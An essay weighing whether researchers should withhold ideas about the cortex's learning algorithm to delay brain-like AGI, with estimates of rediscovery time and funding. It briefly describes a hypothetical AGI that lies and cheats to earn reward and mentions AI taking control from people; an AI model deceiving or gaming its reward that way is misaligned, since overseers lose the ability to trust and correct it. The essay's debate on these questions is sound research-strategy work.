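In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that the path to AGI is "bottlenecked by researchers playing with toy models", who publish their results openly. He hopes they keep failing until there is a better plan for making brain-like AGI safe. If he is right that the cortical algorithm is the missing piece, then a correct new conjecture about it is likely to remove a bottleneck to AGI.

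In 2020 he had guessed that if a scientist discovered the exact algorithm for one part of the cortex, superhuman AGI would be "years but not decades" away, though he said he was not basing this on very much. One reason was that people who lose part of the brain in early childhood can sometimes use other parts instead, which suggests that the parts work in similar ways. Another was that engineers could look up how the brain is wired in textbooks on its development. He added that somebody who rejected the idea that the cortex is uniform would give a very different answer.

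In 2025 he made a stronger claim about a later stage. He thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years to reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this to take between zero and two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario built around language models, allows millions of person-years for the same gap. The 2025 claim doesn't conflict with the 2020 figure, because the 2020 figure starts from the discovery of an algorithm and the 2025 one from its first impressive results.

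His main argument for such a short gap concerns how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models become useful early by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation limits them to a level near existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that took little more. He concludes that a brain-like system would have overcome nearly every obstacle to superintelligence by the time it could do intellectual work that language models cannot. He also challenges people who expect gradual progress to name an obstacle that hundreds of person-years of experiments would not remove, even though the system could already do impressive things.

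The 100,000 existing papers on the brain would shorten the gap further. Byrnes thinks that once people understood in outline how the brain figures things out, they could quickly search this literature for the tricks they still lacked. An idea that supplied the outline would then make much of this existing work more useful.

Herd, who shares much of Byrnes's picture of the brain, doubted in a comment on the essay that anyone would work out the cortex's learning algorithm all at once. He thought reproducing it would probably take a good deal of work and experiment, and he doubted that it would be vastly more efficient than a language model. Engineers design language models to suit computers, whereas evolution fitted cortical learning to the local processing that living tissue allows. He was also doubtful because he had concluded, during his years in O'Reilly's laboratory, that the available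 data and the hand-built simulations were too loose to settle how cortical learning works.

Herd thought it would be an infohazard for Byrnes to share the reasoning behind his confidence, so instead of asking for it, he asked Byrnes to consider privately whether such systems might work badly for a good while before they worked well. Because of this restraint, they did not settle a question that bears on whether restraint is worthwhile.

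Byrnes replied that researchers have been working out the algorithm for decades and that he doesn't expect it to appear all at once. He claims that the years of poor performance will come while language models and other existing methods can still do everything the system can, but better and more cheaply. He thinks that by the time that changes, people will also have made the algorithm run efficiently on ordinary chips, as some are already trying to do.

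This makes P(bottleneck) hard to judge by looking at the field. If Byrnes is right, toy models would look much the same whether researchers were one idea short of superintelligence or twenty. Nothing based on the brain works very well yet, but an author could not infer from this that publishing is safe, or that the next idea would be the last. If Herd is right, systems would improve visibly as researchers got closer, and authors could become more careful as the results got better. Publishing might still bring AGI forward by as much, but developers would have some time to notice the danger before the systems surpassed them.

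Another objection came from a commenter who argued that even the exact algorithm of the human brain would do nothing interesting without a good training environment and other people to imitate, since children learn from adults and books. Byrnes pointed out that children who had no grammatical language to copy created Nicaraguan Sign Language. He agreed that a programmer would have to set up the training but did not expect this to be hard. His minimal setup would let the system move around and stack blocks in existing virtual worlds and give it free access to the internet, especially YouTube.

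In the Asterisk essay, Marblestone divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and says that the field has largely mastered the first two. He thinks the least explored part is the training signals, the rewards and measures of error that tell a system what to learn. On his view, a conjecture about how the cortex learns would add to something AI developers already do well, so its P(bottleneck) would be low. Byrnes disagrees because he thinks the cortex uses a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. P(bottleneck) depends more on which of them is right than on any refinement of the estimates.

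### How soon someone else would find it

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries with a single author would have become multiples if rivals had not stopped work when they saw the result in print. On this view, the last factor in the product is usually small.

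A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. The psychologist Dean Simonton later found that the numbers of independent discoverers roughly fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. If the average number of discoverers per possible discovery were one, about 58% of the discoveries made would have a single discoverer. Lists of multiples are thus compatible with most discoveries happening only once. An author also can't learn much from them about how long others would take to reach the same idea, and a delay of six months is very different from one of thirty years.

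In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, Wentworth (2024) advises researchers who want to make a difference to study discoveries that nobody else was close to making, and notes that nobody seems to have listed them. A researcher who fears making a difference would want the same list. A reply objects that such cases are hard to verify unless people neglected the discovery for a long time, as they did with Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Mendel published a correct and new idea, but nobody used it, and several scientists found the laws again decades later. He gets the credit but may have had little effect on the course of biology.

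Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, is a more contested example, debated at length on the forum LessWrong. One side holds that Shannon surprised nearly everyone, because engineers had assumed that each kind of message needed its own kind of channel, and he showed that a single number describes the capacity of any channel. They contrast this with the transistor, also invented at Bell Labs, which several groups were already working towards. The other side points out that Ralph Hartley had published on the transmission of information in 1928, and asks which practical task would have taken even five years longer without Shannon. A theory can change how people think without helping them build anything much sooner, and it only counts as acceleration if they build something sooner.

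The two sides nearly agreed that rediscovery takes longer when nobody has recognized the problem. Many people knew they wanted a better amplifier than the vacuum tube, but few knew that there was a general question about information to answer. Neuroscientists have known about the problem of the cortical algorithm for decades and many of them work on it, so a detail that Byrnes noticed may not escape them for long. Herd's theory of how one thought leads to the next may address a less recognized problem, because neuroscientists pay less attention to comprehensive theories. If so, the broad outline Herd withheld could have taken longer to rediscover than the details Byrnes withheld.

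A well-known problem can also stay unsolved for a long time. Byrnes makes this point in *Foom & Doom 1* to answer the objection that if a much better kind of AI existed, someone would already have found it. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven after years with a million-dollar prize. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions seldom arrive long after they became possible, but gives a few exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

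He also thinks that if one group were far ahead, kept its algorithms secret and chose to go slowly, it could stretch the final stage by months at best. That estimate applies to a developer on the verge of success, when others need little to catch up. Withholding an idea much earlier could gain more time, if others would be slow to find it.

### A few outlier ideas or many small ones

These estimates reflect a disagreement about how science advances. Beren Millidge, a researcher in both neuroscience and AI, thinks AI safety writers rely too much on a "great man" theory in which one genius solves the problem. He accepts that some researchers contribute far more than others, but argues that progress in almost all fields comes from many people building on one another's work. He adds that most of the people who have advanced machine learning since 2012 were not experts in it at the time.

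A critic replied that the dispute should be about ideas, not people. Quantum mechanics and information theory each grew out of a few compact ideas, and most later work applied them. A small group could find such an idea, and many people could then work out its consequences at the same time. Another participant answered that applications matter more than the critic allowed. Steelmakers made progress long before they had a theory of steel, and deep learning advanced mostly through more computing power and data, while the theory lagged behind.

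Byrnes expects a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and he offers the brain as evidence that one exists. The brain's design has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people have invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design. This is a good argument that a short description of the learning method exists, but it is weaker evidence that one person could supply it, since researchers may have to find several parts separately. The argument also doesn't show how many parts are still missing.

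If progress depends on many small steps, no single step is the bottleneck, so the product is the wrong way to calculate the effect of any one of them. Suppose brain-like AGI needs a thousand comparable steps and would take twenty years. Supplying one step would save about a week if the steps had to follow one another, and less if people could work on many at once or would soon have found that step anyway. Silence by one author would then achieve very little. If progress depends on a few outlier ideas, nearly all conjectures are harmless and a handful could bring AGI forward by years. Withholding those few would matter a lot, but an author would have to recognize them in advance or withhold many harmless ideas as well.

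The best measurements of algorithmic progress come from language models. By one estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations from that period by removing them from small models, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate from the wider literature that the innovations they did not test add less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than a hundredfold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

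*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its own paper, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations that help more as computing power grows, so small experiments miss most of their value. This finding is closer to the outlier view, since a few ideas produced most of the gains. But those ideas worked so well only because companies kept building bigger computers, so publishing one early would have sped up little until the computers arrived.

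Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail without limits on computing power. The lesson may not carry over to ideas about the brain. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) examines the popular account that language models improve through a long tail of small advances. In a note added to the earlier essay in July 2026, he called that account somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he wrote, it depends on features of language models that brain-like AGI would not share, above all their reliance on data and computing power. If a brain-like AGI needs only one graphics card, a new idea about the cortex would not have to wait for bigger computers. His case for silence therefore depends heavily on his estimate of how much computing power brain-like AGI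 needs, and he prefers not to explain the grounds for that estimate in full.

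## How many others are studying the cortex, and whether language models have overtaken them

A withheld idea delays AGI only until somebody else finds it, so the value of withholding it depends on how many other people are looking. In 2020 Byrnes called his contribution negligible, but he did not say how many people he was comparing himself with. Neuroscience has tens of thousands of researchers, but perhaps only a few hundred people propose a learning method for the cortex and try to run it on a computer.

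### Neuroscience as a whole

The Society for Neuroscience (SfN), a US professional body, holds the field's largest annual meeting. SfN counted 21,093 people at the 2025 meeting in San Diego, 577 of them online only. About 27% came from outside the United States, and students were the largest category of members, at 43%. Many neuroscientists never attend, so the field must be larger than that.

Counts of neuroscience papers differ widely because they depend on what is counted as neuroscience. According to *Worldwide Trends in Brain Research*, the number of brain-related documents added to the Web of Science database grew from a few hundred a year in the 1950s to over 30,000 a year in the 1990s and over 100,000 by 2023. *Methods for ‘State of Neuroscience 2025’ interactive map* (2025), from the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes a much narrower count of about 346,000 papers published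 between 1975 and 2024 in journals that cover only neuroscience. That averages roughly 7,000 a year, but the count leaves out general journals such as *Nature*, and the average includes decades when the field was smaller.

Most of these papers have little to do with how the cortex learns. *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), an overview by The Transmitter, found a bias towards research that aims at treatments, though The Transmitter suspects that authors stress clinical goals even when their work is basic. Researchers also told The Transmitter that computational neuroscience, which builds mathematical models of the brain, is advancing faster than other subfields. More neuroscientists than before come from mathematics and physics. So the part of the field most like Byrnes, a physicist who turned to theory, seems to be growing.

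### Public money

The best-known US programme for basic brain research is the BRAIN Initiative, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run since 2013. Its budget fell from $680 million in fiscal year 2023 to $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, according to the initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Congress raised it to $429 million for 2026, as SfN's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports.

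Most of that rise came from the 21st Century Cures Act, which gives the programme a sum each year that Congress fixed in advance. The Transmitter reports that this sum went from $91 million to $195 million. Congress added only $4 million to the regular base of $230 million. The Cures Act money then stops. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organizations are asking for $468 million for 2027 to fill the gap. A summary of the House bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists no direct Cures Act funding for that year. If Congress leaves the base unchanged and adds nothing, the programme will have about $234 million, a third of what it had in 2023.

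NIH spending on all neuroscience-related projects more than doubled between 2008 and 2024, according to The Transmitter, and the BRAIN Initiative is a small part of it, so these cuts do not mean that neuroscience is collapsing. But the damage goes beyond that programme. SfN's *Storms and Strength at Neuroscience 2025* describes waves of cancelled grants and training programmes, and hiring freezes. The 33 neuroscientists whom The Transmitter surveyed receive about 60% of their funding from governments.

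With fewer academic researchers, it would take longer for somebody else to find a withheld idea. Researchers told The Transmitter that the cuts may also push scientists into partnerships with industry. People in industry are closer to those who could turn an idea about the cortex into software. Both effects would make withholding ideas somewhat more valuable, though nobody has measured either.

### Abundant data and scarce theories

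In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), one of the most ambitious recent studies of the cortex. The agency wanted to improve machine learning by reverse-engineering the cortex's algorithms. More than 150 scientists worked on the project, and they published their main results in *Nature* in 2025. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and photographed the same cubic millimetre of tissue and traced its wiring. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses, the connections between neurons.

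The MICrONS team's wiring map captures a single moment, so it can't show the rule by which the connections changed. But theorists can use it to check conjectures about which cells in one layer connect to which cells in another, so wrong conjectures about wiring should be rejected sooner than before.

The reader who questioned Byrnes in 2020 thought that neuroscience in general had this problem. The reader suggested that the field has so much data and so few theories that a theorist makes progress by ignoring many findings. Most neuroscientists may feel that this would be irresponsible before they had tested many assumptions. The reader compared them to people who want to know what roads are for and spend their careers measuring the angles of stop-sign poles.

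Byrnes agreed that theories were scarce and answered with a thought experiment. In a world without machine learning, aliens drop a trained image classifier, and scientists try to find out how it works. Nine-tenths of them study its parts, finding one that detects corners and another that detects red circles on green backgrounds, and they could go on like this forever. The other tenth work out that somebody made the classifier by adjusting a network, step by step, to reduce its errors on labelled pictures. They still have plenty to learn, but their remaining questions are of a different kind and can all be answered eventually.

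Byrnes made up the proportions, and he conceded that the story was a bit unfair to the majority, because the brain's wiring does create some specialized regions. If the story is roughly right, the size of neuroscience is a poor guide to how soon somebody will find the cortical learning algorithm, because nearly all those researchers could succeed at their work without finding it.

A large literature also doesn't guarantee that anyone in AI will use its ideas, which can be public for decades without speeding up progress much. Herd's example is the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that learns new things quickly and stores them apart from older knowledge. It later replays the important ones so that the rest of the brain can absorb them slowly, without overwriting what it already knows. Herd calls this old news in his field, cognitive neuroscience, and says it doesn't seem to have carried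 over to AI. He overstates this a little, because game-playing systems have used a form of replay for years, but it is a fair complaint about language models.

### The groups that try to run a cortical algorithm

Far fewer people write down how the cortex might work and build it. Hawkins's followers at the Thousand Brains Project do so in public, as Clay explained, and O'Reilly's laboratory has done so for decades. O'Reilly trained under Jay McClelland, who co-wrote the two volumes of 1986 and 1987 that made neural networks a standard way to model thought. The laboratory published results from its models, but Herd says their purpose was to illustrate principles of human thinking. O'Reilly's group might therefore discover something about the cortex, but it is less clear that the group wants to turn it into a powerful AI.

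The Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes and Herd, wants to build AGI on principles taken from the brain. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, co-founded it in 2020. In December 2025 Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognizes faces, with more than $600 million over ten years. Two months later McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised over $1 billion over the next decade for a second programme, which will try to build the AGI itself.

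Together the two promises average about $160 million a year. That is more than a third of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget, and about two-thirds of what the initiative would have left if the Cures Act money were not replaced. Money promised over ten years may not all be spent, and the BRAIN Initiative pays for much besides the cortex. Even so, one donor can now match a good part of the funding for the US government's flagship programme.

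Byrnes took the vocabulary of message passing from George. In 2021, in a discussion of a book by Hawkins, a reader asked Byrnes for more about the cortex. He replied that anyone who wanted the "gory details" of its algorithm and would read only one author should read George. George developed a theory of the cortex with Hawkins at Numenta, then co-founded Vicarious, which became known for software that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious, and George then worked at Google DeepMind on agents with memory and planning. He now leads a large project to build AGI at the institute that pays for Byrnes's safety research, and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla has come with him from DeepMind.

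Its research plan includes topics that matter to Byrnes's argument. McCaleb lists three problems for George's team: how agents keep adapting to a changing world, how they assign rewards to the right actions when feedback is rare, and how they organize memory in levels. The second is credit assignment, on which Byrnes gave his best guess in 2020. Tsao's group will supply experiments. QOSHE's *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), a copy of a Forbes article, describes plans to record neurons in mice with tiny brain implants as they run mazes, and later to do similar work in monkeys and people. The researchers would turn the findings into code and use it to come up with new experiments.

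George told Forbes that he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. Astera's job advertisement *Research Scientist/Engineer* lists 57 employees for the whole institute, though such listings are often out of date.

Astera also says it will share its neuroscience programme's results, data and code as they come, and that it will be "delighted if others take our ideas and build on them". McCaleb favours openness for AGI too, because he thinks progress will come faster from work spread across the field than from locking insights away. He thinks brain-inspired systems should be safer because people could understand them more easily than today's models. Byrnes's reply to Hawkins, that the danger lies in the systems' motives, applies here too.

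Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which excerpts a Wired report, describes another funded venture, Flourish, where neuroscientists and AI researchers will work side by side. The neuroscientists will run their own laboratory experiments to look for clues in the brain's architecture. Flourish's founders, Reardon and Williams, admit they do not yet know how to match the brain. Reardon argues that something must be wrong with a system that needs to read every book twenty times to learn English, when a baby needs only a couple of hundred thousand utterances.

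Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has raised $1 billion for AMI, according to QOSHE. AMI works on "world models", which learn an internal picture of how things behave. It resembles Astera more in its doubts about language models than in its interest in the cortex, so it is a borderline case in a count of people trying to copy the cortex. Including every critic of today's methods would make that count far larger.

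Several of these projects also share a history. George, who worked with Hawkins, and Herd, who worked with O'Reilly, are both now at Astera. People who have worked together tend to know and overlook the same ideas, so thirty researchers with a common background may amount to far fewer than thirty independent searches.

### Which group to count

The table gives a size for each group and the expected number of years before someone in it independently finds a withheld idea. The calculation gives each person a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the idea in any year, which is an invented rate. The expected wait in years is 1 divided by the product of the group's size and this rate.

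| Group | Rough size | Basis for the size | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neuroscientists | 21,000 or more | Attendance at the 2025 SfN meeting | 17 days |
| People who propose algorithms for the cortex and run them | 250 | A guess: fifty theories with five active people each | 4 years |
| George's team at Astera | 30 | His hope for the end of 2026 | 33 years |

If every neuroscientist were equally likely to find the same ideas, Byrnes could hardly delay their discovery by withholding them. Under the middle row's assumptions, his silence could cause a meaningful delay. The bottom row underestimates the chance of rediscovery because other groups exist, but it shows how long even a well-funded team could take to find a difficult idea.

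The middle row is probably closest to the right comparison for Byrnes's details, since the people who build such models are the most likely to produce them. The estimate of 250 is rough. Byrnes has counted dozens of theories, and five active people per theory could be too many for an abandoned theory or too few for a popular one. The true figure could plausibly be 100, which would make the wait ten years, or 1,000, which would make it one year.

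Past failure provides another check. If 250 people had worked on the whole algorithm for thirty years, they would have put in 7,500 person-years without finding it. A crude first guess is then a 1 in 7,500 chance of success for each further person-year, or about thirty more years for a group of that size. A single part should be easier to find than the whole. New money and better data should also speed up the search, which may be why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI sooner than this estimate suggests.

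Byrnes has reasons to think that a small group could succeed. In the same 2021 discussion, someone asked why the cortical algorithm should be simple enough for people to understand. Byrnes answered that most of the work seems to happen in units of about 100 neurons, but noted that mathematicians can fail to understand even tiny systems. He preferred the argument that a single method able to learn to parse a scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine has to rest on simple, general principles, for example, that things seen once are likely to turn up again. He added that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had learned a language and a good deal about the world by a method people fully understand.

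If Byrnes is right that the principles are simple, a newcomer with the right idea matters more than a laboratory with a thousand workers. The headcount is then a worse guide, and an outsider's conjecture is a little more dangerous. But somebody else among the few hundred researchers is also more likely to reach the same idea, since several people tend to notice simple principles.

Herd should compare himself with the researchers trying to explain how one thought leads to the next. If there were only a few dozen of them, his silence could have mattered more than Byrnes's. He has since given a different reason for thinking it didn't.

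### Herd's reason: language models got there first

Herd says that language models have eclipsed brain-like approaches, but he still sees similarities between the models and brains. He compares the models to the cortical areas that handle language, with more stored knowledge than a person has, and thinks that the way they let earlier words affect later ones serves a similar function to the brain's feedback connections. They also reason in a series of steps, as people do when they deliberate. Herd's unpublished theory is about how a brain produces such a series, and AI developers got models to produce one without it.

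He thinks there is a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI able to take control from people will be an advanced language model with more human-like memory and planning added. In 2023 he expected developers to add these quickly by wrapping language models in other software, and he admits that he was largely wrong about the speed and the order. The early attempts were slow to become useful. By 2026 he could point to coding tools that keep notes, hold a list of goals and periodically remind the model of them. Ordinary engineering had begun to fill the gaps in memory and planning, with little help from theories of the cortex.

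Herd's 50% to 90% chance for language models leaves 10% to 50% for everything else, including brain-like AGI. The product in the previous section measured how far an idea would speed up brain-like AGI, but it has no factor for the chance that another kind of AI arrives first. Adding one would cut the specialist's four months to between twelve days and two months, and less if other kinds of AI take part of the remainder. On Herd's view, then, the case for withholding an idea about the cortex has become much weaker but has not disappeared.

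His reason also relies on hindsight. Around 2004 nobody knew that language models would lead the field, and a researcher who then thought brain-like AGI possible within his lifetime had grounds for caution. The theory could also turn out to be useful for improving language models. Herd says it is indirectly relevant to predicting how agents built on them will work, because these agents follow the same broad strategy as human thought. Developers already have systems that reason in steps, so the theory's remaining value would probably lie in how to choose the next step well, which Herd has published on for years.

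### Byrnes's reply: language models will stall

Byrnes thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. In his review of 2025, he described brain-like AGI as closer to the programs that learned to play Atari games and Go by trial and error than to this decade's language models. He guessed that the methods behind language models would produce increasingly impressive tools, then plateau before reaching AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. He admitted that the plateau had not happened yet and joked that it was due any day.

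Language models kept improving through 2026, so the plateau he predicted has not yet come. Each year without one is some evidence against his forecast, but the forecast is hard to test because it allows tools to become amazing before they stall. Better scores on tests of coding or mathematics fit both men's views, whereas an AI that could run a company or a research programme for years without people would fit only Herd's.

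McCaleb and George agree with Byrnes. QOSHE reports that the two men bonded over their doubts that larger versions of today's models would produce AGI. McCaleb thinks these models can predict, as the brain does, but lack its planning, decision-making and motivation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Forbes that AGI will need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than one big one. If he is right, a single withheld idea is unlikely to be all that AGI still needs.

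McCaleb complains that commercial investment concentrates on scaling up one kind of model and leaves the alternatives unexplored. Anyone who accepts Byrnes's view and fears brain-like AGI has reason to welcome this neglect, because the focus on language models has kept money and talent away from the search for the cortical algorithm, and so has lengthened the time before somebody else finds a withheld idea. Byrnes called the brain-like scenario far more under-resourced than the language-model one, though he was speaking of safety research.

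A visible plateau in language models would end that protection. Companies with large budgets would look for another method, and the brain is an obvious place to look. They would hire the few people with theories of the cortex and search old forum posts for ideas. Published conjectures would then have many more users than they do now. The larger number of researchers would also soon rediscover whatever had stayed private, so withholding an idea would stop protecting it within a few years of the plateau. Astera and Flourish may be early examples of this shift.

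This suggests that Byrnes's restraint is reasonable on his own assumptions but has little effect. One institute's decision to put 30 researchers on brain-inspired AGI and publish what they find could easily outweigh anything one writer withholds. That doesn't mean he should publish, because a writer who thinks others are making a mistake gains nothing by joining in unless his idea is useful enough for safety to justify the risk.

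### Whether AI systems could find the ideas themselves

AI systems built on language models now do parts of scientific research, so they may work out what Byrnes and Herd withheld. Outsiders can only infer whether this has happened, because they cannot compare a system's conjecture with an undisclosed idea.

Language models suit some parts of the problem. They can get through far more of the 100,000 new documents a year than any person can. If theories are scarce because neuroscientists fear looking irresponsible, that fear wouldn't limit a language model, which will propose as many theories as anyone asks for. It can also write the code to simulate each one. If 1,000 copies were working on the cortex, each with a tenth of a human specialist's chance of finding a given idea, they would add the equivalent of 100 people to the 250 in the table. The expected wait would then fall from four years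 to a little under three.

The estimate is generous, because copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. A thousand copies may produce the same hundred ideas many times over and all miss the same others.

Checking ideas is harder still. Automated research works best when a score immediately shows whether a change has helped. If Byrnes's comparison with rocket fuel is right, a correct account of one part of the cortex might not raise any score on its own, so a system that kept only what raised its score would discard it. The system could test conjectures against maps such as the MICrONS one, but some questions need new experiments on living animals, which take time even if the theorizing is fast.

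Byrnes has said that at the end of 2025 he was showing nearly all his complete drafts to language models to catch typos and unexplained jargon. He found their advice usually bad but sometimes useful, and he did not use them as partners in new research. This is one person's experience, and the models have improved since.

AI research tools would also help whoever wanted to use an idea after its publication. Turning a sketch into software once required a willing specialist, but might now require only an instruction to a machine. The tools therefore shorten the delay that withholding an idea can achieve, but make publication riskier during that time. Which effect is larger depends on the author, because machines that read everything proportionally increase the chance of use most for an obscure writer's ideas. For the amateur in the earlier example, suppose that the tools halve the time to rediscovery,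 from two years to one, and triple the chance that somebody uses the idea, from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected acceleration rises by half. The specialist's idea already had an even chance of being used. If the tools raise that chance to 0.7 and cut the time to rediscovery from five years to two and a half, the expected acceleration falls by almost a third.

Herd thinks a language model that could work out the cortical algorithm unaided would probably be close to dangerous already, so keeping the idea from it would achieve little. Byrnes's view allows for a period when language models can find the algorithm but still fall short of AGI. In that period, his silence could fail even if he is right about the cortex, because the models he expects to stall would have helped build their successor.

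## Whether publishing on innate drives carries its own risk

Byrnes's silence about the cortex may delay AGI very little, so the effect of his work depends largely on what he publishes about innate drives. He publishes his work on drives because he expects it to help safety much more than it helps anyone build more powerful AI. He defended this assumption when a reader asked whether some of what he learned about social instincts would be too dangerous to publish.

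### Why the social drives should add little capability

Byrnes describes learning within a lifetime as roughly model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system builds a model of the world and uses it to plan for reward. He thinks most questions about how this works are highly relevant to capability, such as how the brain updates the model and how it estimates the value of a plan, but that the question of what the brain rewards is mostly irrelevant. By this reasoning, a writer can publish on how the brain calculates its rewards but should be careful about publishing on how it learns from them.

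The reader also worried that an account of social instincts would help someone build an AI that is good at handling people. Byrnes answered with his usual example of high-functioning sociopaths, who lack some normal social instincts but can be more socially skilled than other people. Someone with a good mental model of a car engine can make it do what they want without caring about it, and an intelligent system could use a model of a person in the same way.

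Elsewhere he has made the broader claim that a quite simple reward function would be enough for an AI far more capable than people or today's language models, though its goals would be dangerous. If so, nobody needs a theory of compassion to build a powerful AI. P(bottleneck) in the earlier formula would be close to zero, and so would the expected acceleration, however many people read the theory.

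In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a team that already has a powerful brain-like AGI, which lies and cheats to earn its reward. The team asks him what reward function to write instead. If developers ignore social drives until then, a published theory of those drives can't have made the AGI arrive sooner.

### The 2023 argument about brain mapping

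Byrnes applied the same reasoning to a whole technology in 2023, when he asked whether faster progress in connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, would make the arrival of AGI go better or worse. He concluded that it would help, for these reasons:

1. Connections in the cortex mostly record what an animal has learned. A map of them is like a list of a trained neural network's settings, which gives only indirect evidence of the method that produced them.
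2. Researchers already have probably hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, as well as a map of a cubic millimetre of it, so further maps would add little.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specific circuits that do specific jobs, so their wiring is much of what a researcher needs to know.
4. Researchers seldom measure these circuits unless a disease gives them a reason. They know a lot about hunger circuits, for example, because of obesity. Cheap maps would help to fill the gaps.

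He thought good maps of human brains might also make whole brain emulation more realistic. This would mean running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. He would like it to be an option because people would know roughly what motives the copy had.

Byrnes compared how much a new technique would add to each kind of knowledge. That is a better test than asking whether a technique can reveal anything about the cortex, since almost any tool in neuroscience can. But the result depends heavily on how much is already known. A map shows which types of cell connect to which, as well as what one animal has learned, and Byrnes counts the brain's neural architecture among the capability-relevant subjects. If existing papers already cover that architecture well, new maps are fairly harmless. The US agency behind the MICrONS map hoped to improve machine learning, so it evidently thought there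 was more to learn.

Researchers will also choose which regions to map. In the same argument, Byrnes complained that almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning regions, and that they are interested only in the small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem that connect directly to those regions. Unless somebody pays for maps of the steering circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, researchers may use better tools first on the learning regions, which he would rather leave alone.

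Byrnes is seriously concerned that the drives behind human social life may differ even from those of chimpanzees, so a safety researcher studying these drives may need a map of a human brain. A map of a mouse brain would probably be enough to find the learning algorithm, if mammals share roughly the same one, as Byrnes thinks they do. Smaller brains are easier to map, so the maps useful for advancing AI capabilities could arrive before those needed for safety.

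Byrnes thought it was not crazy to hope for maps of whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s, but stressed that this was a weak claim. A software engineer at a Princeton laboratory that had led the mapping of an adult fruit fly's brain replied that even mapping a whole mouse brain within about a decade was somewhat optimistic, largely because people still have to check the computer's tracing of each neuron. Maps of the human steering circuits won't help make brain-like AGI safe if they arrive after it does.

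Another writer thinks that research aimed at whole brain emulation does more harm than good, because partial emulations would help AI developers long before anyone completed a whole one. The writer treats connectomics as a possible exception and cites Byrnes's argument, but believes it only "a little bit".

### Drives that a learner may need

The rule is least reliable for drives that a learning system needs before it can become capable, and curiosity is the clearest case. Machine-learning researchers struggled for years with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player scores so rarely that a program exploring at random learns almost nothing. Curiosity rewards, which a program receives for reaching something new, helped researchers overcome this problem.

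Byrnes suspects that curiosity alone would not be enough, because a learner that was only curious might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. So he also lists a pull towards faces and speech. The human brainstem has a mechanism that directs attention to faces, and he strongly suspects that there is another for speech sounds.

He expects developers to find these drives fairly easy to supply, but he also says a steering system good enough for AGI might be very hard to build. The risk of publishing depends on how hard the drives are to supply. An article about them would save almost no time if a competent programmer could supply them after a few attempts, but if they are hard, a correct account of how the brain implements them could remove a real obstacle.

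Marblestone's view of the brain makes publishing on drives look riskier. He explains in Asterisk that evolution trained animals with many intermediate rewards, because direct rewards for survival and reproduction would come too late to learn from. These include rewards for play and exploration, which help young animals learn skills they will need later. He considers such training signals the least explored part of AI. If they are a large part of why people learn so much in one lifetime, publishing on drives could help AI developers more than publishing on the cortex, and Byrnes would be withholding the safer part of his work.

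Byrnes thinks people can do many things that language models can't, such as starting and running innovative companies, but that their reward functions are not the reason. His example of sociopaths can't settle this, because a sociopath may lack guilt but still have loved play and been interested in faces and voices as a child.

Byrnes wants many more people to work on rewards. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he calls for research into what kind of reward function, if any, would produce an AGI that cares about human welfare for its own sake. He also wrote a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, to help newcomers get started. According to a reply in the discussion of the 2025 post, the field includes curiosity, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people want from what they do) and reward shaping (giving a learner small rewards on the way to a goal). Reward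 shaping is a standard way to make training faster, so a larger field would also produce results that any developer could use.

### Who would use the findings

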